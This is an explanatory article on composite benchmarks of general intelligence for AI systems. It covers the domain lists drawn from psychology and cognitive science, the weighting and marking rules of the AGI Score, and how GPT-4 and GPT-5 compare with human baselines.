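# Composite benchmarks of general intelligence for AI systems and their comparison with human baselines

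## What these benchmarks measure and why they are built

A composite benchmark tests an AI system in several areas of ability. Its builders report the results together and often add them up into one score. Psychologists have tested people in a similar way for more than a century, using batteries of short tests of memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities. The builders of AI composites borrow from that practice because they want evidence about general intelligence, and a high score in one area is weak evidence of ability in the others. Most also compare the system with people, since definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refer to what humans can do.

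### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a stake in Astra's success, since OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

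Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but this definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term now belongs to marketing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. In March, Huang had offered the ability to create a $1 billion company as a criterion, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found no mention of it in the September post.

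A week after the launch, the AGI Society tried to supply what was missing with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. Some of the results were strong. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

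The proposed tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on a number of the proposed dimensions, and for the imitation game the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that he doubted there would ever be a single test.

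If no single test is enough, the natural solution is to use many, but interpreting the results requires knowing what each test covers and how people do on it. Astra's scores of 97.6% and 41.4%, for example, come from tests of unrelated difficulty, so they don't necessarily show a strength and a weakness. An ordinary adult would score about zero on FrontierMath Tier 4.

### Domains, profiles and baselines

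A domain is a broad area of ability that a composite scores separately, such as reasoning or memory. A system's capability profile is the set of its domain scores before they are combined. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. In a hypothetical example, the builders of a composite test two AI systems and 200 adults on three domains of 100 tasks each.

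| Tasks solved (%) | Reasoning | Memory | Visual perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Median of the 200 adults | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Both systems average 60, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. Yet A has what researchers call a jagged profile, with a very high score in one domain and a very low one in another. It would be the better choice for a hard puzzle but a poor one for any job that requires remembering what happened last week. The human baseline also changes how to interpret individual scores. A's 70% in visual perception is well below the median adult's 90%, while B's lower score of 60% in reasoning is above the human median. The bottom row does not describe any particular person, because the median adult in reasoning and the median adult in memory are probably different people.

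### What the builders take from psychology

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared a small group of schoolchildren's marks in several subjects and their scores on a pitch discrimination test. All the correlations were positive, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music, the weakest pair. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every large collection of cognitive tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

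Spearman's method for explaining such a table grew into factor analysis. Suppose a person's score on a test, measured in standard deviations from the average, is the sum of two parts. The first is λ × g, where g varies from person to person and λ, the test's "loading", is the weight of g in that test. The second is a remainder specific to the test. If the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 will therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

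The analyst calculates the loadings from the correlations. Here (0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the first loading, 0.8. This square is the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for. For the three tests, the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. One factor never fits real data exactly, and the analyst adds further factors where a cluster of tests correlates more strongly than g alone would predict.

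The g in this calculation is the general factor, which summarises differences among the people in a sample. If everyone in the sample had the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to g, even though none of them could reason without it. So g describes a population, and a similar factor among AI models might not mean the same thing.

The further factors matter more for the choice of domains. Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) from crystallised ability (using what one has learned), and John Horn added more broad abilities to these two. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels. Psychologists later merged the two lines of work into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Its bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span or spelling. These are grouped into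 perhaps ten or so broad abilities, depending on the version, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top level is g, which Horn never accepted. The middle level gives builders of composite benchmarks a ready-made list of domains supported by a great deal of human data.

Psychologists usually report a person's result as a percentile, the percentage of a comparison group that scored lower. This is different from the percentage of tasks solved. Someone who solves 60 tasks out of 100 is at the 84th percentile if 84% of the group solved fewer, but the same score might put them near the bottom of a group of engineers. Percentiles are also unevenly spaced. On the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th requires a gain of about 4 points, while moving from the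 89th to the 99th requires more than 16.

### From single tasks to levels of AGI

For most of the field's history, AI researchers measured progress one task at a time. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Later benchmarks combined several tasks. GLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, averaged scores on nine language tasks. Models overtook its human baseline in about a year, but no one concluded that they understood language as people do. Meanwhile, researchers doing more theoretical work had been asking what such tests should measure.

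Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the most general answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. The measure is in effect a composite with infinitely many domains and a fixed rule for weighting them. It has no human baseline, and nobody can run it, because no procedure can compute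 K in general. The weights also depend on the programming language used. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a related test that can be run in practice, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated environments and suits agents of very different speeds and abilities.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill at fixed tasks. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at such a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the skill then reflects the developer more than the system. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks lie from the old. Two systems that play a game equally well can thus differ greatly in intelligence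 if one needed ten games to learn it and the other ten million. Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of small puzzles with coloured grids, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, also measures efficiency, by comparing the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, made a similar criticism of current models when he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than they have and would learn much better.

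In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed *Levels of AGI*, which treats generality and performance as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, to use Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues measured performance against adults who have the relevant skill: a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and they classed the chatbots of the day as emerging general systems. This scheme makes it possible to state a claim like Brockman's precisely. But Morris and colleagues only discussed what a suitable benchmark would need and did not build one,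 which would have required choosing the tasks and testing people on them.

### Three kinds of composite

The composites now in use arrive at a score in quite different ways. Some adapt batteries of human ability tests to machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from CHC theory, weights them equally and calls the total the AGI Score. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, March 2026) also has ten domains, which Fortune (2026) describes as cognitive faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Because a battery starts from a theory of which abilities should be present, it shows which ones are missing. However, human abilities may be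 the wrong ones to test for in a machine.

Other composites are weighted averages of existing benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best known. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs each new model on a set of published tests and averages the results with fixed weights. This is quick enough to keep up with new releases and useful to buyers choosing a model. However, the index's coverage depends on which tests already exist, and those lean towards coding, mathematics and science.

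The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a statistically fitted ability scale. Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks and uses them to estimate both how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. If one model gets 80% on an easy test and another gets 80% on a hard one, their plain averages are equal, but the second model ranks higher on a fitted scale. The models do not all have to take the same tests, which makes comparisons over several years possible. However, the units are arbitrary, and a score does not translate directly into what a person can do.

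A claim that a model "leads on general intelligence" can mean that it covers more of the human range, has the best average on a chosen set of tests, or scores highest on a fitted scale. A model could lead on one of these measures and trail on another.

### The order of the work

Builders make much the same decisions in roughly the same order, whichever route they take. They choose the domains, write or select tasks for each, and decide how to mark the answers. Next they fix the test conditions: which tools the system may use, what it may remember between tasks and how long it gets. If the composite has a human baseline, they collect it after fixing these conditions, because results from people without a calculator are of little use for judging a system that had one. They then combine the domain scores or fit a common scale. Last, they check whether the scores are related closely enough to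 justify a single number. If they are not, the problem may go back as far as the choice of domains.

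## Choosing the domains

A composite can reveal a weakness only in the domains it tests. If it doesn't test memory, a system that forgets everything overnight loses no points. Two recent lists of domains, one used for the AGI Score and the other from Google DeepMind, each have ten entries based on research on people. But they differ on memory, speed, learning, self-knowledge and the body, partly because they draw on different kinds of research.

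### A list from test scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* from CHC theory. They argue that a test of general intelligence should cover the abilities people have, because people are the only existing example of it, and that CHC theory is the best-supported account of those abilities. Adopting the theory also gives benchmark builders many existing task types to draw on, because publishers have revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests along CHC lines since the late 1990s.

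Three of the domains cover learned material (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing), and three cover memory (working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval). The other four are on-the-spot reasoning, speed, and the processing of sights and of sounds. Each domain contains several narrow abilities with sample questions. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or want. In one question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the test-taker has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould.

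The list mostly follows CHC theory but divides long-term memory and speed differently. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2016) describes a version of the theory with ten broad abilities, including one for long-term storage and retrieval and two for speed (processing speed and reaction speed). Hendrycks and colleagues have two domains for long-term memory and one for speed. The total is still ten, but under equal weights the change doubles the share of long-term memory and halves that of speed. Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew had already split long-term memory in their 2018 revision of the theory, and McGrew is also a co-author of the AGI paper.

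### A list from cognitive science

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, call their domains faculties. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** extracting and processing information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements and computer actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands of a task.
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction.
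- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions and making inferences.
- **Metacognition:** knowing about one's own thinking, monitoring it and controlling it.
- **Executive functions:** planning, suppressing habitual responses, switching between tasks and other abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal.

The other two are composite faculties, which combine several of the basic ones. Problem solving means finding effective solutions in a particular area, and social cognition means interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

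This list draws on evidence from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Factor analysis misses any ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, such as knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. An experiment can isolate such an ability, and a study of patients can show what happens when it is missing. This broader evidence is useful because a machine may well lack an ability that every adult has. However, it leaves more to the judgement of whoever draws up the list, because no calculation determines where one faculty ends and another begins.

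Burnell and colleagues offer their ten domains as a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate this link.

Neither paper maps its list onto the other, so the matches below are approximate.

| Domain in Hendrycks and colleagues | What it covers | Nearest faculties in Burnell and colleagues |
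|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, correct English | Perception, generation |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adapting to feedback | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition |
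| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | Executive functions, memory |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining associations, the gist of stories, exact sequences | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and names fluently, avoiding hallucination | Memory, executive functions |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images and video | Perception, generation, problem solving |
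| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | Perception, generation |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks, including reading and reaction time | None (measured separately) |
| No domain of its own | | Attention, metacognition |

How abilities are divided into domains affects how visible a weakness in social cognition is. Hendrycks and colleagues split social cognition across three domains, with empathy under general knowledge, recognising emotions in faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. A socially inept system would lose a few points in each of these domains, whereas on Burnell and colleagues' profile it would have one conspicuously low score.

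### Where the lists disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues separate storing new information from retrieving old information because models can fail at either one. To test storage, they ask about the main conflict in a film that the user showed the system last weekend. To test retrieval, they ask for Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place and check whether the system makes one up. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. Developers often use working memory, another domain, to make up for the lack of storage. They put a whole codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, so the model appears to remember the project. But this takes a lot of computation, and it fails on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

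Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty. They regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share, so they ask only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They divide memory by content into facts, events, skills and intentions (such as remembering to buy milk), and also count forgetting, the removal of outdated information, as an ability. They put working memory under executive functions because it requires attention and sometimes reasoning. This scheme makes fewer assumptions about how a machine works, but it puts knowledge of chemistry in the same faculty as memory of last week. If a model scored 95 on facts and 5 on events, the average of 50 would describe neither ability, so an evaluator using this list would need to report the separate scores as well.

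The AGI Score includes speed as a domain because CHC theory does. People who react quickly also tend to do somewhat better on other cognitive tests, but Hernández-Orallo questioned whether there is any reason to expect the same of machines. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but point out that it also depends on hardware and network connections. They would measure it across all the faculties and report it separately. This seems better, because moving a model to faster chips could raise its AGI Score without changing its other abilities. The results still have to include speed somewhere, because a self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to respond to it.

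Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a separate faculty and list six kinds, including learning from rewards, by watching others and through practice. In the AGI Score, learning falls mostly under long-term memory storage, where many of the tasks require the system to recall a story, a list or a user's preferences. Fewer points go to learning to do something new. The clearest example is adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback and is worth one point out of 100. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, as Chollet argues, the score gives very little weight to the ability that matters most.

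The AGI Score has no domain for metacognition. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. A knowledge test would give it 60%. A test of metacognition would also show that its confidence was 30 points too high, which matters to anyone deciding when to check its work. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest with their hallucination test, which penalises invented answers but doesn't measure the system's confidence. The gap probably comes from CHC theory, which is based on factor analysis of intelligence tests. Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measured, and intelligence tests rarely record how confident people are in their answers.

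However, a framework can name a faculty without providing a test for it. When Google DeepMind released its framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) identified five of the framework's ten faculties as having the largest gap in evaluations: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The company announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing the missing tests.

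The last disagreement is about whether to include physical abilities such as movement and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. A system could therefore score 100% and still fail Wozniak's coffee test. Their reason is only partly convincing, since making coffee takes skilled control as well as a good mechanical hand. Hernández-Orallo draws a more natural line between how a system controls its sensors and actuators, which is a concern of AI, and how strong they are, which is not. Burnell and colleagues include motor control under generation but leave touch, smell and temperature out of their first version, because nobody yet knows how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. CHC theory doesn't settle the question, since its fuller versions include abilities for touch and movement only provisionally.

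### The case for a human list

The simplest argument for borrowing a list of domains from human psychology rests on defining AGI as matching people. Under that definition, a test for AGI has to cover what people can do, whether or not the machine does it the same way.

Human abilities also change slowly. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a 2025 chapter from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, argues that a framework based on these abilities stays stable while AI benchmarks go out of date. It is easier for policymakers to follow, too, because a list of basic abilities fits on a page, while a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks.

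Perhaps the strongest argument for starting from human abilities is that AI researchers test some abilities far more than others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks required no social understanding or spatial reasoning. Someone who built a list of domains from those benchmarks might never notice that these two were missing, but would easily notice if they started from human abilities instead.

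### Objections to a human list

Psychologists disagree about CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2019 discussions of its strengths and limitations, one by Wasserman and one by Canivez and Youngstrom (*Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*). One long-standing problem is that Horn rejected the general factor that the theory puts at the top of its hierarchy.

The broad abilities, which the AGI Score relies on, can also be hard to measure separately from g. If a memory test has a loading of 0.7 on g and 0.3 on a separate memory factor, then g accounts for 49% of the variation in scores and the memory factor for 9% (the squares of the loadings). When broad abilities account for so little beyond g, different analysts can find different numbers of them in the same data, and someone's score on one of them may add little to what their overall score already shows.

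This criticism matters more to a psychologist diagnosing a patient than to someone building an AI test. The builder needs the domains to cover the range of cognitive abilities, and they can do so even if their exact boundaries are disputed. But the criticism does make the number ten, and the equal weighting of the ten domains, matters of convention. Hendrycks and colleagues don't answer the critics of CHC theory point by point, but they concede that their list isn't exhaustive and that other collections of tasks and other weights could be reasonable. The criticism applies less to Burnell and colleagues, who don't depend on CHC theory. They acknowledge that many debates about human cognition are unsettled, and describe their taxonomy as a practical starting point, not a definitive account.

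A deeper objection is that abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines to take IQ tests. As Hernández-Orallo recounts, it averaged about 96 over twelve tests, close to the human average of 100, although it scored as low as 59 on one of them. Sanghi and Dowe had programmed it for kinds of question they had seen beforehand, and they said it wasn't intelligent. Its score was evidence only of its ability to solve such puzzles, whereas an ordinary score from a person is also evidence of ordinary ability at many other things, because these abilities are correlated in people.

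In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call a related mistake the "ascription fallacy", which is concluding from a machine's human-level output that it produces that output the way people do. They criticize Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments, rather than either list of domains, but their warning applies to any test named after a human ability. For example, a high score for "working memory" doesn't show that the system has anything resembling human working memory.

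Burnell and colleagues reply that their faculties describe what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out to be irrelevant to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues claim more, saying they investigate whether AI systems possess the underlying narrow abilities that people have. They test these abilities one by one so that a system can't use a strength in one to compensate for a weakness in another. This would have revealed the gaps in Sanghi and Dowe's program, which had no general knowledge, memory for events or hearing. But testing abilities separately doesn't show that the ten domains are the natural divisions of a machine's abilities, which only data from machines can establish.

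Machines can also do things that people can't. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and generating images directly. They expect future versions of the taxonomy to include such abilities. The current version already includes a language model's ability to receive text directly as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), whereas people read by sight or touch. Burnell and colleagues therefore classify text as a separate form of perception, and expect an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

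Hendrycks and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by defining AGI as human-level AI and using a separate term, superintelligence, for systems that go far beyond it. They aren't entirely consistent about this. Three of the ten points for visual processing are for generating images and short videos, and one of the sample tasks is to produce a clip of somebody typing, which few well-educated adults could do without a camera.

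### Two lists built differently

The OECD published nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 outside experts. They cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The indicators are meant to help governments anticipate changes in work and education, and they include manipulation and robotic intelligence because many jobs involve handling objects and moving around. A follow-up paper, *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations and finds that current AI is closest to meeting those of occupations that involve routine information processing and administrative work.

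Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts based their ratings on test results, or on their own judgement where there were none, as was often the case for creativity and social interaction. They completed their ratings in November 2024, before the release of GPT-5, and placed AI between levels 2 and 3 on every scale.

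The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But some of the scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 5 doesn't always mean the same thing. The ratings also describe the state of the art in each area, not any particular system, so a chatbot could reach level 5 in language and a robot could reach it in manipulation without anyone having built a system that does both. To use the indicators as a test of AGI, an evaluator would have to apply all nine to the same system.

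Zhou and colleagues, whose work *Nature* published in 2026, began with tasks instead of systems. They wrote 18 scales that describe how much a question demands of whoever answers it, from 0 (nothing) to 5 and above. Eleven are for cognitive abilities:

- attention and scanning
- verbal comprehension
- verbal expression
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- identifying relevant information
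- critical thinking
- knowing what one knows
- modelling other minds
- logical reasoning
- quantitative reasoning
- spatial and physical reasoning

Five more cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The remaining two are how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring any particular ability. How hard the answer is to guess is measured separately and not counted among the 18.

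The cognitive scales go back to an earlier taxonomy that combined research on people, animals and AI. Its designers wanted abilities that would make sense for both people and machines. Zhou and colleagues say that "reasoning" and "comprehension" meet this criterion, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" do not, because those two terms reveal little about an AI system. The criterion would therefore exclude two domains of the AGI Score.

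For example, in a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o rate all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed closely with the ones five people settled on for a sample.

They then estimated each model's ability from its answers. For a given scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve of roughly this form:

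P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here d is the demand of the question, a is the model's ability and s is the steepness of the curve. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If s were 1, it would get about 79% of level 3 questions right and about 33% of level 5 questions.

Because each question's level is fixed, adding harder questions to a benchmark lowers a model's percentage score but should leave its estimated ability about the same. The scales can also explain a failure. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its ability on the second scale is too low.

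The results offer some support for dividing machine abilities along roughly human lines. Among the 15 language models in the study, knowledge depended mainly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and social understanding improved most in models trained to reason at length before answering. If knowledge and reasoning were a single ability in these models, they would have risen together. However, this first version of the scales covers only text, and the researchers left out hearing because it didn't apply to language models. The scales are therefore better for explaining what a benchmark measures than for deciding whether a system covers the whole human range.

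### Questions for judging a list

Anyone assessing the domains of a new composite could start with these questions:

- **What could the builders' method have found?** Lists drawn from intelligence tests contain only what those tests measure, and lists drawn from popular AI benchmarks repeat their gaps.
- **Can someone write a task that is hard in one domain and easy in another?** If nobody can manage this for a pair of domains, they are probably one domain counted twice. Zhou and colleagues apply a similar test to their own scales.
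- **Where would a known weakness show up?** Pick a fault such as overconfidence or forgetting, and look for the domain whose score would fall. If the fault is spread thinly over several domains, the profile may hide it.
- **Could the score rise without any gain in ability?** Faster hardware is the obvious case.
- **What could a system with full marks still fail to do?** The answer should be something that the builders' own definition of general intelligence doesn't require.
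- **Does every domain have usable tests?** An ability that exists only as a heading contributes guesswork to the result.
- **Did one system earn all the scores?** Nine specialised systems, each excellent in its own domain, don't add up to a general one.

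## Writing the tasks and marking them

After choosing a domain, benchmark builders must decide which tasks represent it, what counts as success and how many points success earns. The AGI Score is a good example because Hendrycks and colleagues published sample tasks for all ten domains, along with their marking rules and results.

### From a domain to points

Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as deliberately but flexibly controlling one's attention to solve new problems for which learned habits aren't enough. They give this domain 10 of the 100 points and divide those 10 among five abilities.

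| Ability | Points | Example task | Pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | Work out who has a master's degree from statements about who knows whom | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Find the missing piece of a pattern | Percentile among people on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps she picked up are mouldy | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
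| Planning | 1 | Fit visits to three cities into 14 days | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench BlocksWorld | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, and notice when it changes | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

In the planning example, a traveller wants to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect London with the other two cities, but not Bucharest with Reykjavik. The stays add up to 16 days, so they fit into 14 only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The traveller therefore has to start in Reykjavik (days 1 to 7), continue to London (days 7 to 10) and finish in Bucharest (days 10 to 14). The reasoning isn't difficult, but a model that misses one condition will get the plan wrong.

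Induction has its own marking rule, based on how a system compares with people on Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the pattern and choose the missing shape. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in words. The picture and word versions are worth 2 points each. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th upwards. GPT-5's 2 out of 4 could therefore mean that it reached the 90th percentile on one version and fell below the 50th on the other, or that it scored between the 50th and 90th on both.

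The other pass marks also differ in meaning. Those for LogiQA 2.0, FANToM and ToMBench are human scores on those tests, whereas the 90% for planning is just a round number. Some marks are sufficient, so a system that reaches 86% on LogiQA 2.0 gets the two points for deduction unless the grader finds that it memorised the answers or fails when the questions change slightly. The marks for theory of mind and planning are necessary but not sufficient, so a grader could still withhold the points from a system that reached them.

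### Marking vision

Visual processing also has 10 points, but a system often has to pass several tests to earn any of them.

- **Perception (4 points):** There are five tasks: recognising images, describing images, spotting what is odd or missing in an image, describing short clips, and judging whether a clip is plausible. A system that is proficient at one of them gets 2 points, and it needs all five to get 4.
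- **Generation (3 points):** A system gets one point each for simple images, complicated images and short videos. The prompts include a horse with eight legs and an amplifier knob numbered from 1 to 11.
- **Visual reasoning (2 points):** The tasks include rotating and folding shapes mentally, reading charts and clocks, and choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. A system has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks.
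- **Spatial scanning (1 point):** A system has to trace paths through mazes, count the people in a picture, join dots and do several similar tasks, all proficiently.

GPT-5 got 2 points for perception, 2 for generation and none for the rest. The 2 for perception could mean that it was proficient at one of the five tasks or at four of them. The scoring for visual reasoning is stricter. A model that scored 95% on four of the benchmarks and 79% on the fifth, which tests clock reading, would get zero points, the same as a model that can't process images at all.

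Rules like these make the AGI Score move in jumps. If a model improved from 40% to 79% on all five visual reasoning benchmarks, its score wouldn't change, but it would rise by two points if the model's successor then reached 81%. Anyone comparing two models closely needs the underlying test results as well as the marks.

### The GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
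|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2), adaptation (1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Visual (3), auditory (2), combining senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generation (1), scanning (1) |
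| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm and music (1 each) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten timed tasks |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Hendrycks and colleagues report GPT-5's total as 57% on the project's website but 58% in one version of the paper. The difference is in working memory, where GPT-5 has 5 points in the paper's summary but its detailed marks add up to 4.

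The zeros have several causes. GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because the version that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed couldn't process images or sound.

Both models got nothing for long-term memory storage because of how the test works. The tester presents some information, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or an invented cipher, and asks about it in a new session after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. External tools such as internet search are switched off. Neither model changes its weights in response to what a user tells it, so without some kind of external memory it starts the new session knowing nothing about the story. (Whether a memory tool should count as part of the system is a question about test conditions.)

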